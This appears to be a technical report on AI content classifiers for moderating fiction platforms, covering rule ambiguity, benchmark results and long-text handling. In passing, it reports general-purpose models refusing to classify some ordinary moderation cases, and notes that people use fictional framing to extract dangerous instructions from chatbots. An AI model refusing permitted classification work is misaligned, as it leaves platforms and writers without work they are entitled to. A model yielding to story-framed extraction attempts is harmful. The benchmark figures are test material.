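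Stories of recovery were a difficult case. Vys cites research on the Papageno effect, the finding that stories of hope and recovery can help protect people against suicide. But it considers the effect unproven for younger teenagers, and it accepted a greater risk of removing too much for that group. S2 in the worked policy treats recovery the same way at both ratings. A platform whose Teen rating admits 13-year-olds might want to reconsider that rule, or to allow Noor's passage but keep it out of recommendations.

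To check the policy, people at Vys labelled more than 1,100 items under both versions. They included many that warranted removal, because a random sample would have contained too few.

### Rules that resist precise wording

Making some rules precise would turn them into different rules. A platform might want to ban "gratuitous" violence or exempt works of "literary merit". Whether violence is gratuitous depends on what the scene contributes to the story, and literary merit depends on the whole work and on who is reading it, so neither can be judged from particular words in a passage.

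A platform could replace "gratuitous" with a countable test, such as whether wound detail runs for more than three consecutive sentences. Two moderators would nearly always agree on whether a scene broke that rule. But the rule would flag a careful account of a field hospital and allow a single pointless line of gore. Even a poor countable substitute for "literary merit" is hard to think of.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to measure how badly a rule divides its readers. They show people a set of cases and ask whether the rule permits or prohibits each one. In a simplified form, if x is the share of readers who think the rule permits a case, the disagreement about that case is:

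d = 4x(1 − x)

If five of ten moderators consider a stabbing gratuitous, d is 1, the maximum. If nine of ten do, d is 0.36, and if all ten do, it is 0. The rule's score is the average of d over all the cases. A platform can compare two drafts of the rule by scoring them on the same scenes with the same moderators, but the scores are meaningful only within that comparison.

Dong and colleagues also tried simulating the readers with a language model. On 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with real people's scores. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked even worse. For important decisions, a platform should therefore ask real moderators, and perhaps some writers.

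Zentropi's founders accept that their approach has limits here. Willner gives "this feels creepy" as an example of a standard a machine may be unable to interpret. But the CoPE paper, which he co-wrote, suggests that this limit may be useful because it forces a platform to spell out its criteria instead of assuming everyone shares them.

Palla and colleagues warn that if models handle structured rules best, policy writers may start to favour rules that a model can process over rules that a community needs. Complex questions would become yes-or-no judgements, and platforms would grow more alike. They compare this to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines made American local stations conform to mainstream norms. In fiction, rules written for models would probably hurt books that use ugly material for a serious purpose, because precise rules leave out that purpose.

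One reply is that people apply vague rules unevenly too. Yang and Crosier Samuel, in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies*, describe a Harvard class that discussed a real Facebook post that pictured and quoted the Nazi leader Joseph Goebbels. Meta's policy prohibited content that "praises" or "substantially supports" such figures. Facebook's moderators had removed the post, and users appealed, saying it was meant to criticize false information. After a long debate, the students were split almost evenly. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews such cases independently, decided that the post should be allowed.

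One class and one post are limited evidence, but Dong and colleagues cite broader research in which people judged whether one statement followed from another. On many examples, people still disagreed after the researchers collected more judgements and gave them more context. On a fiction platform, such disagreement means two writers can submit similar scenes and get opposite decisions, depending on which moderator reviews them.

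Vague rules can cover cases that nobody foresaw, and they let a moderator treat a war novel differently from a string of gory scenes. But they may not help people with opposing views accept the same rule. Dong and colleagues used simulated readers to score the ambiguity of proposals in public discussions of ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, and found that more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups. A platform should therefore not count on the word "gratuitous" to satisfy both its horror writers and its readers' parents.

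Human moderators are inconsistent, which is a good reason to make rules precise wherever the text is enough to decide the question. But the objection that precise rules lose something still stands, because H1 and H2, though they treat every writer alike, would still allow the novel that presents the Duke as right about foreigners.

A platform can keep both kinds of rule if it applies them at different stages. The classifier can apply a precise test, such as wound detail in more than three consecutive sentences, and reply REVIEW instead of VIOLATES. A moderator then reads the surrounding chapter and decides whether the violence is gratuitous. This misses scenes that don't meet the test, and it requires enough moderators to read what the classifier sends them. Palla and colleagues also recommend keeping a library of difficult real cases to find where yes-or-no rules fail. If moderators repeatedly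 reach the same decision about one kind of scene, the platform can add an example of it to the policy.

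## How accurately the classifiers apply rules in tests

OpenAI, *SafePyramid* and a team at the bank Capital One have all measured how often gpt-oss-safeguard gets its verdicts right. Their scores for the smaller of the two models range from 0% to 100%, because the tests differ greatly in how hard the rules are and in what counts as a correct answer.

### OpenAI's own figures

In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model matched the expected label under every policy. It also tested the models on the public moderation set it had released in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public collection of real messages to a chatbot.

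| Model | Every label right (internal test) | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% in the first column doesn't mean that the larger safeguard model got most of its labels wrong. Suppose it labels a text correctly under any one policy with probability a, and that its mistakes under different policies are independent. With k policies:

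share of texts with every label right = a^k

OpenAI does not state how many policies it supplied, so the 46.3% score cannot be converted into an accuracy for a single policy. If mistakes on different policies were independent, the score would correspond to an accuracy of about 86% on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. Mistakes tend to cluster on difficult texts, so the true accuracy on a single policy would be somewhat lower than these estimates.

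The first column is more useful for comparing models. Training on policies raised the larger model's score by about 14 points over its base model, gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller model's by about 11. Both safeguard models also scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. OpenAI calls this "especially surprising". But OpenAI trained the models and ran the test, so the safeguard models may have been trained on similar policies.

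The models' scores are closer together on the public sets. For the 2022 set, OpenAI used its internal safety policies and adapted one that had changed since the texts were labelled. The safeguard models scored three points higher than gpt-5-thinking. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt by hand, and gpt-5-thinking scored one or two points higher than the safeguard models. The smaller safeguard model did as well as the larger one on both sets, which is encouraging for a platform that can only afford the smaller one, at least if its rules are simple.

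These F1 scores are not comparable with Llama Guard's 0.872 on the 2022 texts, which was an area under the precision-recall curve.

### Rules, exceptions and invented vocabularies

*SafePyramid*, which researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne published in June 2026, sets a harder task. A classifier receives a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a numbered list of rules for the chatbot, and has to name every rule the chatbot broke. There are 1,000 conversations on ten subjects. Each comes with three policies, 3,000 in all, of increasing difficulty:

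- The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules, which a classifier can check one by one. Roughly half are distractors, rules on the same subject as the conversation that the chatbot did not break.
- The middle level keeps those rules and adds exceptions to them and conditions that make them stricter, for a total of about 29.
- The hardest policies have about 33 rules in a vocabulary invented for the test. One of them governs conversations by whether they have entered "Lapsed Standing", a status that the policy defines and that exists nowhere else.

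Two invented rules for Teen stories show how an exception changes the answer:

- **R1.** A passage must not describe a wound.
- **R2.** If a character is treating the wound, R1 does not apply. The passage must then not mention the weapon, and it breaks R2 if it does.

The sentence "Ines packed gauze into the hole in his side and felt it fill" breaks R1 if R1 is the only rule. If the policy also includes R2, the sentence breaks no rule, because Ines is treating the wound. If the writer changes "the hole in his side" to "the hole the bayonet had left", the sentence breaks R2 but still not R1. A classifier that answered "R1" for the revised sentence would correctly detect a violation but name the wrong rule, and *SafePyramid* would score the answer as a miss.

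Many of the benchmark's exceptions replace one requirement with another that the chatbot can also break. In one conversation, a user wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot breaks six of the 17 independent rules. After the researchers add 13 exceptions and conditions, it breaks seven, only three of which were among the original six.

The strictest measure is the exact match. If P is the set of rules the classifier names and G is the set in the answer key:

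exact match = cases where P = G / all scored cases

The researchers also report a disagreement rate, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It takes all the rules that appear in either set and calculates the share that appear in only one:

disagreement = (rules only in P + rules only in G) / rules in P or G

They sum the numerator and denominator of this fraction over all cases before dividing. In the conversation about recordings, a classifier that ignored every exception and condition would name the original six rules. Three of these would be wrong, and it would miss four of the seven correct rules. The two sets contain ten different rules in total, and seven of those appear in only one set, so the disagreement is 70%.

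The table gives the exact matches. In the rows marked "one at a time", the researchers asked about each rule separately, supplied the parts of the policy relevant to it, and combined the answers.

| Classifier | Rules judged | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
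| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These figures are low partly because, again, small error rates compound across rules. A classifier that judged each of 16 independent rules with 94% accuracy would get all of them right in only about 37% of cases, close to the larger safeguard model's 38.6%.

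Strict scoring does not explain the fall to 2.0%, because the model's disagreement rate also rose from 18.0% to 52.3% when the researchers added exceptions and conditions. This rate is the share of all rules in the model's answers or the answer key that appear in only one of the two. GPT-5.5's rate rose only from 10.3% to 15.3%.

### One rule at a time

When the researchers asked about one rule at a time, the larger safeguard model's performance almost recovered. Its exact matches on exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, above GPT-5.5's rate with the whole policy, and its disagreement rate fell to 13.6%. The model can evidently apply an exception when it appears next to the rule it modifies, but it has trouble finding the relevant exceptions among 29 rules and keeping track of them all.

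A fiction platform can use this result directly, because the people who wrote its policy know which rules belong together. The policy for Teen and Mature stories in the previous section would split into three prompts: one for wound detail, one with both rules on hateful speech, and one with both rules on self-harm. The platform's software would then apply the order of precedence by simply comparing the labels. This takes three runs per passage instead of one, and a policy with 29 rules could take up to 29 runs.

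That policy may not need splitting. Its five rules take up about 450 tokens, which is within the 400 to 600 that OpenAI recommends. In *SafePyramid*, the exceptions and conditions alone add about 1,200 tokens to the average prompt, so the policies at that level are well above the recommended length. Because the benchmark has no short policies with exceptions, it can't show how much of the collapse came from the exceptions and how much from the length. A platform could find out by running the same labelled chapters under the whole policy and under its separate parts.

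Splitting the policy helped much less with the unfamiliar frameworks, where the larger safeguard model reached only 8.0%. The researchers designed these frameworks so that a model could not rely on what it already knew, and few platforms would write anything so strange. The result is still a reason to prefer ordinary words to coined ones. A classifier that overlooked the policy's definition of "wound detail" would still be roughly right about its meaning, but it could not work out the meaning of a term like "Class 2 content" without the definition.

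GPT-5.5 gained little on average from separate questions. Its exact matches rose on exceptions and conditions but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on independent rules. Larger models also improved when run inside coding tools such as Claude Code, which let a model work through a task in several steps. On a subset of 900 cases, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's exact matches on exceptions and conditions from 33.3% to 41.1%.

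General-purpose models also sometimes refused to classify cases, which matters for dark fiction. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases when given the whole policy, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The larger safeguard model refused 0.5% and the smaller one 4.0%. The scores exclude refused cases, but a platform would still have to handle them. If it sent every refusal to a moderator, a refusal rate like GPT-5.5's would add about 790 items per 10,000 chapters to those the model flagged.

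The answer key came largely from AI models. Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, three other models wrote the policies, and a majority vote of three models decided whether each rule was broken. Experts then checked random samples, agreed with the models more than 90% of the time and removed disputed cases. Nobody measured how accurately trained moderators would perform the same task, so the classifiers' scores can't be compared with human performance. The moderators' score might be lower than one would expect, because a moderator who agreed with the key on 97% of rules would match it exactly on only about 41% of policies with 29 rules, if the disagreements were independent.

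### Keyword matching and dialogue

With independent rules, distractors caused few of the models' errors. In most errors, often more than 90%, the model misread clear evidence in the conversation about a rule.

In a sample of these errors by GPT-5.5, the researchers traced 54% to matching on surface features. One rule prohibited the chatbot from suggesting that AI could qualify as a co-author based on the amount of text it had generated. The chatbot told the user that if an AI drafted large portions of a paper, "some might argue it deserves credit", but that most academic guidelines rule out AI co-authors because AI is a tool. GPT-5.5 flagged this as a violation. The reply's wording resembled the rule's, but the chatbot had attributed the opinion to other people and then rejected it.

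Fiction is full of sentences like this. Consider a rule that the narrator of a story must not call a religious group less than human, and this invented passage:

> The old law called them animals. Tam's grandmother had hidden two of them in the cellar, and she would not have the word in her house.

The narrator reports an insult, attributes it to a law and describes a woman who rejects it. A classifier that matches keywords would find a narrator, a group of people and the word "animals", and would flag the passage. Dialogue makes attribution even harder, because a speaker may quote somebody else, lie, joke or be answered three lines later. Writers also often leave out "he said" once the reader knows who is talking. Rules H1 and H2 in the previous section depend entirely on who is speaking, so a platform with such rules should look for attribution errors first.

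GPT-5.5 sometimes dropped a qualifying word from a rule, which accounted for 58% of the sampled errors on distractors. For example, when a rule banned giving "exact" deletion dates for biometric data, it flagged the vague advice to "delete it after the event, perhaps". A classifier that dropped "graphic" from Episode's ban on graphic descriptions of self-harm would flag any description of self-harm.

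GPT-5.5 also applied exceptions when the conversation did not meet their conditions, which caused 43% of the sampled errors on exception rules. One exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of a case and did not want practical criteria for moderators. GPT-5.5 applied it because the user had asked an ethical question, even though the user's next message asked for detailed criteria. On a fiction platform, a model could similarly misapply a rule that permits a sexual reference "only as a brief allusion" by allowing a text based on one coy sentence, despite the explicit paragraph after it.

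GPT-5.5 also misapplied conditions when the policy was rewritten with invented vocabulary. In one conversation, it correctly used a condition to decide whether another rule was broken when the policy was in ordinary language, but listed the conditions themselves as broken rules when given the rewritten policy. False flags of this type rose from 2% to 26% per case.

These percentages describe GPT-5.5. The researchers did not publish the same breakdown of causes for gpt-oss-safeguard, which made more errors and may have made different kinds of errors.

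### A comparison that includes Llama Guard

*SafePyramid* leaves out fixed classifiers because they cannot take an arbitrary list of rules. Capital One's researchers tested several in *AdaGuard* (Rad, Dai and colleagues, October 2026). They also built a classifier called AdaGuard, which is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' classifier of the same name for AI agents. The test used user messages from six datasets. Five are standard collections of harmful and harmless requests. For the sixth, language models wrote new policies, and each message came with an average of about seven.

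A message counted as a violation if it broke any policy that came with it. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for violations and permitted messages.

| Classifier | Average F1, all six sets | F1 on the new policies | Seconds per message | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 74.6 | 73.7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 83.3 | 79.6 | 2.34 | 58 |
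| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5 | 86.7 | 8.12 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium effort | 90.0 | 86.6 | 22.12 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0 | 77.7 | 62.97 | 1,600 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion weights | 90.3 | 88.8 | 3.91 | 121 |
| AdaGuard, selective reasoning | 90.3 | 88.2 | 7.45 | 669 |

At low effort, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 16 points higher than Llama Guard 3 and took about ten times as long. On the new policies, it scored 13 points higher. This is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of classifier, though the current Llama Guard is version 4.

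Gemma 4, a general-purpose Google model without special training as a classifier, had the highest score on the new policies, ahead of both AdaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Rad and colleagues asked it for verdicts without a written explanation, and it took less than half as long as gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort. A platform choosing a policy-reading classifier should therefore include a recent general-purpose model in its own trial.

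The times depend heavily on the equipment and software. In this test gpt-oss-safeguard generated about 25 tokens a second, and AdaGuard generated about 90 when it reasoned. The two models use a similar number of weights for each token, 3.6 billion for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and roughly 4 billion for AdaGuard, so some of the difference in speed may come from how the researchers ran them. At 90 tokens a second, the 199 tokens of a low-effort answer would take a little over two seconds.

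An average F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier flags too much harmless content or misses too many violations. *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for moderation models that measures the two separately, found one model that flagged 85% of harmless content and another that missed 54% of harmful content. Dedicated safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several of them missed more violations on subjects not listed in their documentation. Fiction platforms have many rules on such subjects. A horror site couldn't tell from the average whether the 82.0 at high effort came from extra flags or missed violations.

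### Choosing when to reason

AdaGuard is designed to skip written reasoning on easy cases. For each policy it receives, the model first predicts whether the decision is difficult. If so, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Otherwise, it gives only the verdict. If a platform had one rule against advertising and another on glorified violence, the model would ideally write out its reasoning only for the violence rule.

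Rad and colleagues trained this behaviour in two stages. They started with examples in three modes: always reasoning, never reasoning and selective reasoning. To decide which examples were difficult, they had three models judge each one and checked how often they agreed. After this stage the model had learned the format but rarely chose to reason.

They then used reinforcement learning. Whenever the model chose to reason, they also had it judge the same text without reasoning, and they set the reward by comparing the two verdicts:

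| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Basic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0, or +0.8 on an easy case |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

Reasoning that corrected a mistake earned the largest reward, and reasoning that introduced one received the largest penalty. The reward was also adjusted using another AI model's grade of the reasoning's quality. When Rad and colleagues removed the comparison between the two verdicts, the model soon reasoned about nearly everything.

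The fully trained model reasoned on about 32% of the policies in the test. With this selective reasoning, it scored 88.2 on the new policies, the same as when it always reasoned, and took 7.45 seconds per message instead of 11.55. Without reasoning, it scored 86.6 and took 2.64 seconds per message. For many platforms, the extra 1.6 points would not justify nearly tripling the time, but the gain was concentrated in the difficult cases, which on a fiction platform are probably the ones that writers appeal.

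Rad and colleagues have an interest in AdaGuard's success, and at least one of them also worked on DynaGuard. However, they reported that a competitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, had a slightly higher average than their own model, which makes the comparison more credible. The new policies are a weaker test because the same process generated them and the training data. AdaGuard had therefore seen policies of the same style, although not the same categories. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing on policies from real use. One person checked the automatic grades for 82 samples of the generated reasoning and agreed with them about whether the final answer was correct in 93% of cases.

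### More effort, better and worse

In Rad and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 8.5 points lower at high reasoning effort than at low, and took almost eight times as long. Its score fell on all six datasets. *SafePyramid*, however, found that extra effort helped GPT-5.5 with complex rules, reducing its disagreement rate by 3.9 points on exceptions and conditions and by 15.7 points on unfamiliar frameworks.

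The difficulty of the rules explains some of this contrast. Five of Rad and colleagues' six sets concern familiar kinds of harm, where Na also found that reasoning added nothing. In their own model, reasoning barely changed accuracy on easy policies but raised F1 by 7 to 9 points on difficult ones early in training.

But gpt-oss-safeguard got worse rather than just failing to improve, and it also lost nine points on the new policies, some of which were complicated. Reasoning can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Near the end of AdaGuard's training, it did so on about 17% of the policies where the model used it, and corrected a wrong verdict on about 23%. With a net gain that small, a model that reasons for longer could easily end up less accurate.

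A technical cause is also possible. At high effort the model generated 1,600 tokens on average, and some traces must have been much longer. If the test software cut those off before the model reached a verdict, the missing verdicts could have counted as errors. The same model at high effort had the best score in the *Shieldstral* test, which gives some reason to suspect a problem like this.

It is therefore sensible to start gpt-oss-safeguard on low effort. A platform could then try high effort on the rules with exceptions, with no limit on output length, and keep it only where accuracy on the platform's own chapters improves. GPT-5.5's gains are weak evidence that paying more would help gpt-oss-safeguard, because GPT-5.5 is a different and far more capable model.

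### Texts and rules that the tests leave out

None of these tests uses published fiction. *SafePyramid* comes closest in subject matter. Of its 300 scenarios, 30 concern sexual content and 30 concern content moderation, and a few involve stories, such as when a user wants help with an intimate scene between adults or a literary chapter about racism from a victim's point of view. However, the rules govern how the chatbot behaves, for example whether it adds a warning or recommends a lawyer. In a scenario about age checks for a fan-fiction site, the classifier judges the chatbot's advice about the site, not any of the site's stories.

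Some test policies treat fiction as a way to hide harmful requests. When Rad and colleagues asked a language model to write complex policies, they gave it a sample that forbids instructions for illegal acts, including requests "framed as hypothetical, fictional, or educational". This makes sense for a chatbot, since people do try to extract dangerous instructions by asking for a story. On a fiction platform, nearly every text is fiction written without that aim. A classifier that had learned to associate fictional framing with violations could do well under policies like this sample and still wrongly flag a heist novel.

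The test prompts are also shorter than those a fiction platform may need to check a whole chapter. Prompts in *SafePyramid* average between 1,600 and 4,300 tokens, depending on the level, including the policy. A 3,000-word chapter would be nearly as long as the highest of these averages before the platform added any rules.

These test sets, like most published ones, contain far more violations than a real platform does. The average conversation in *SafePyramid* breaks five to seven rules, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often a classifier would flag a text that breaks none. In Rad and colleagues' set of new policies, the average message broke about 19% of the policies paired with it.

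Real rules are scarce in these tests as well. *GuardSet-X* (2025) extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from real policies in several fields, because the same category can mean different things in different places. For example, a privacy violation on social media differs from one in a personnel department. A fiction platform could build a similar test from its own rules and its moderators' past decisions. The test should include plenty of permitted chapters with violence, cruelty or sex, because a classifier is most likely to flag these by mistake. With 300 such chapters, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 15 wrong flags, few enough for a moderator to read the chapters in full.

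## What changes when the text is a story

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of gpt-oss-safeguard on fiction. The closest evidence comes from older classifiers that assigned warnings to fan fiction, language models that predicted the age ratings of films, and safety classifiers that searched long texts for a harmful passage.

People often use even general chatbots for fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT whose users had agreed to share them. Over a third involved generating fiction, including roleplay, fan fiction and erotica, though heavy users accounted for much of it.

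### Warnings for fan fiction

Writers on AO3 attach warnings and tags to their works, which gives researchers millions of labeled stories. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a writer had applied AO3's warning for graphic violence. In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) then tried to predict 36 warnings, which they compiled from the guidelines of eight universities. They collected 7.9 million works and matched 41 million of the writers' tags to these warnings, counting a tag such as "#abuse (like a LOT of abuse)" as a warning for abuse. Six teams tried a similar task with 32 warnings at PAN 2023, a text-analysis competition (Bevendorff et al., 2023).

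| | Works used | Length | Warnings | Best F1, all verdicts pooled | Best F1, averaged over warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolska and colleagues | Three samples from AO3 | Whole stories | 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Not applicable |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | 1,092,322 | Median about 3,000 words | 36 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Bevendorff et al. | 341,246 | 50 to 6,000 words | 32 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The pooled scores are higher because common warnings dominate them. In the study with 36 warnings, the classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.88 for pornography but only 0 to 0.2 for the rarest warnings, many of which concern discrimination. The classifier with the best pooled score still missed 60% of the warnings.

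These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and a current language model would probably beat all of the classifiers. None of them could take a definition of a warning as input, and the best one in the 36-warning study relied on counts of words and short phrases. Another classifier, which processed only the first 512 tokens of each work, did better on stories that fitted within that limit and worse on long ones.

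Using authors' tags as labels is still a problem, because a tag records what the author thought readers should know, and AO3 lets authors opt out of warnings. If a classifier correctly flagged a beating that the author had not tagged, the researchers would count a false positive.

In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) had three readers judge each of 4,135 five-sentence passages from fan fiction for one of eight warnings, such as death or racism. At least one reader wanted a warning on 46% of the passages, but all three did on only 9%. The readers' agreement was 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

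The classifiers in that study, which included GPT-4, mostly averaged 60% to 70% accuracy, and they made more mistakes on passages the readers had disagreed about. Some of the low scores in this research therefore come from the lack of a shared rule. A platform with a precise policy would avoid part of this problem, because its classifier would check whether a passage describes wounds in detail rather than whether a sensitive reader might want a warning.

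### Guessing an age rating

Early attempts to predict age ratings also had limited success. The classifiers in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction* (Qiao and Pope, 2022) had poor accuracy when choosing among several ratings and better accuracy with only two. The paper also reports some evidence that authors had rated their own stories incorrectly.

Newer models come closer to matching published age ratings. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) gave nine language models the complete subtitles of 1,012 films and asked for the minimum age that Common Sense Media recommends for each. The subtitles averaged at least 40,000 tokens per film and did not name the speakers. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the exact age in 34% of cases and came within a year in 81%. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 31% and 79%.

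The two models are about equally accurate, but they tend to err in opposite directions. Gemini set the age too low for 51% of the films and too high for 15%, while GPT-5.6 Sol set it too low for 21% and too high for 48%. If a platform replaced one with the other, many stories near the line between Teen and Mature could change rating.

Models can also be too strict for a particular rating system. The nine models matched French film ratings exactly 32% of the time on average. A program that always gave the most common French rating would have been right 72% of the time. When the models were wrong, they gave a stricter rating 95% of the time. A platform with unusually permissive ratings might see the same tendency, so it should define each level in its policy rather than rely on familiar labels such as "Teen".

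### Villains and role-play

Older toxicity classifiers often wrongly rated text as toxic because it contained violent words. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that the ones its researchers tried reacted strongly to words related to violence and did not account for style or context. One gave a passage in a literary style a toxicity score of 0.99.

False alarms were rare in a newer test of role-play. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) describes simulated conversations between fictional characters, some moral and some immoral. Llama Guard 4 classified each line together with the preceding conversation. When Qwen3-8B played the characters, Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.08% of the moral characters' lines and 0.30% of the immoral characters' lines. These figures rose to 0.15% and 0.69% with a technique that made the characters' dispositions more pronounced.

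These low rates are encouraging for writers of villains, but they could also mean that Llama Guard 4 misses most violations, since the results do not show how many real ones it would have caught. The villains may also have been mild because language models wrote them. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models with strong safety training, notably Anthropic's Claude models, play villains poorly even in an obviously fictional setting. Villains written by human novelists might well trigger more flags.

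### Meaning from outside the passage

**A narrator the book condemns.** Consider this invented opening of a historical novel:

> We were kind masters. I let them sing on Sundays, and when the boy ran I had only the one foot taken.

The narrator is a slaveholder who is proud of his mercy, and the author expects the reader to be horrified by him. No other character objects, and the author never states that he is wrong. A classifier that matches keywords, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in *SafePyramid*, might classify the book as glorifying slavery because the narrator praises himself. Rules H1 and H2 in the worked policy avoid this problem for hateful speech by treating a narrator who takes part in the story as a character.

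Some AI story services might prefer a different rule. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether role-playing models follow their instructions, includes criteria under which a game's antagonist may threaten targets within the fictional world but may not voice hatred that mirrors real prejudice against identifiable groups. A classifier could apply this rule to an orc king fairly easily. The same rule would exclude the slaveholder and much other historical fiction from a platform for novels.

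A classifier may need facts from earlier chapters to judge a scene. Suppose chapter 2 of a romance gives a character's age as 17, and chapter 19 puts that character in a sexual scene without mentioning the age. If the character is still 17, the scene breaks Wattpad's rule, but a classifier that receives only chapter 19 cannot detect this. It could also wrongly flag a scene because other characters call a thirty-year-old woman "the girl". The classifier may also need information about how much time has passed, since the character could be 25 by chapter 19.

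**An event that happens off the page.** In another invented passage, the reader has to infer what happened:

> He locked the study door behind the two of them. When the maid came up at six she found one glass, one shoe, and the window open.

A story can imply a murder without ever mentioning the death. A platform that bans only graphic violence should allow such a story, but one that bans murder in stories for young children should not, and its classifier would have to recognise the implied death. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* that three small language models recognised explicit abuse more consistently than implied abuse. Their texts were mostly social media posts, and hints in a novel can be much subtler.

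**An ending that changes the meaning.** In a novel, a boy might join a gang in chapter 3, enjoy the money and friends it gives him for thirty chapters, and then have to identify his brother's body in the last. Read alone, any of the middle chapters could seem to promote gangs. Researchers have begun to test whether models can connect distant parts of a book. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) introduces a set of questions that each require two or more such parts, and 209 of them ask how a small detail matters elsewhere. The first and last parts that a question requires are typically about half a book apart.

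On a platform like Wattpad, where writers post one chapter at a time, the ending may not exist when the classifier evaluates chapter 10, and no method of reading can solve this. The platform can write rules that do not depend on the ending, or it can treat its decision on an unfinished story as provisional and evaluate the story again when the writer finishes it.

### Chunks, summaries and whole books

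There are three obvious ways to give a long work to a classifier:

| Method | Text the classifier receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | One scene or chapter | Facts, speakers and events from every other chapter |
| Chunks with a running summary | One chapter and a summary of the earlier ones | Details the summary omits, and the earlier chapters' tone |
| Whole text | Everything written so far | Some short violations, because the rest of the text outweighs them |

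Classifying text in very small chunks can produce many false positives. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser had Meta's Llama 3 judge single sentences from a hate speech collection, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. When the models received many sentences at once, they flagged a proportion closer to the true one but missed more of the hateful sentences. A chapter is therefore probably a better unit than a paragraph.

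The platform also has to combine the verdicts on the chunks. One team in the PAN competition gave a work a warning only if more than half of its chunks received it. This might work for a theme that runs through a whole story, but a single graphic murder in a 50-chapter novel would not reach the threshold. Another team read only the first and last 505 words of each work and finished within 0.002 of the best averaged score. Half of the works had fewer than about 2,100 words, so these two excerpts often covered a good part of the story, but they would reveal little about the middle of a novel.

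A running summary can carry a character's age from chapter 2 to chapter 19, but can also lose it. When Nayeem and colleagues asked nine models to summarise films from subtitles, 80% of the summaries omitted a major event and 71% invented one. Summaries of prose might be better, since a novel usually makes clear who is speaking. Still, a summary that wrongly gave a character's age as 16 could cause the classifier to flag every later love scene. A short list of facts that the policy needs, such as ages, dates and the narrator's identity, would be easier for a moderator to check than a plot summary.

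The whole text contains all of this information, but a model may fail to use it. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.8 answered 176 questions about long fiction that each required evidence from several places. It answered all of them correctly when it received only the relevant chapters, typically about 14,000 characters. With every chapter so far, about 80,000 tokens, it got 85% right. With a selection made by a search system, it got 90% right, though the difference between 85% and 90% could be due to chance. Nobody can give a classifier exactly the right chapters, because that requires knowing in advance which ones matter. *Think Before you Write* (2026), a study of character descriptions in books, also notes that passages found by searching are often disconnected and may leave out critical details.

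### A harmful passage in a long text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how text length affects gpt-oss-safeguard. It took short texts from safety benchmarks, placed each among Wikipedia passages that several classifiers had judged harmless, and tested whether 15 classifiers still gave the correct verdict. The table shows the share of harmful texts that four of the classifiers caught at different total lengths.

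| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
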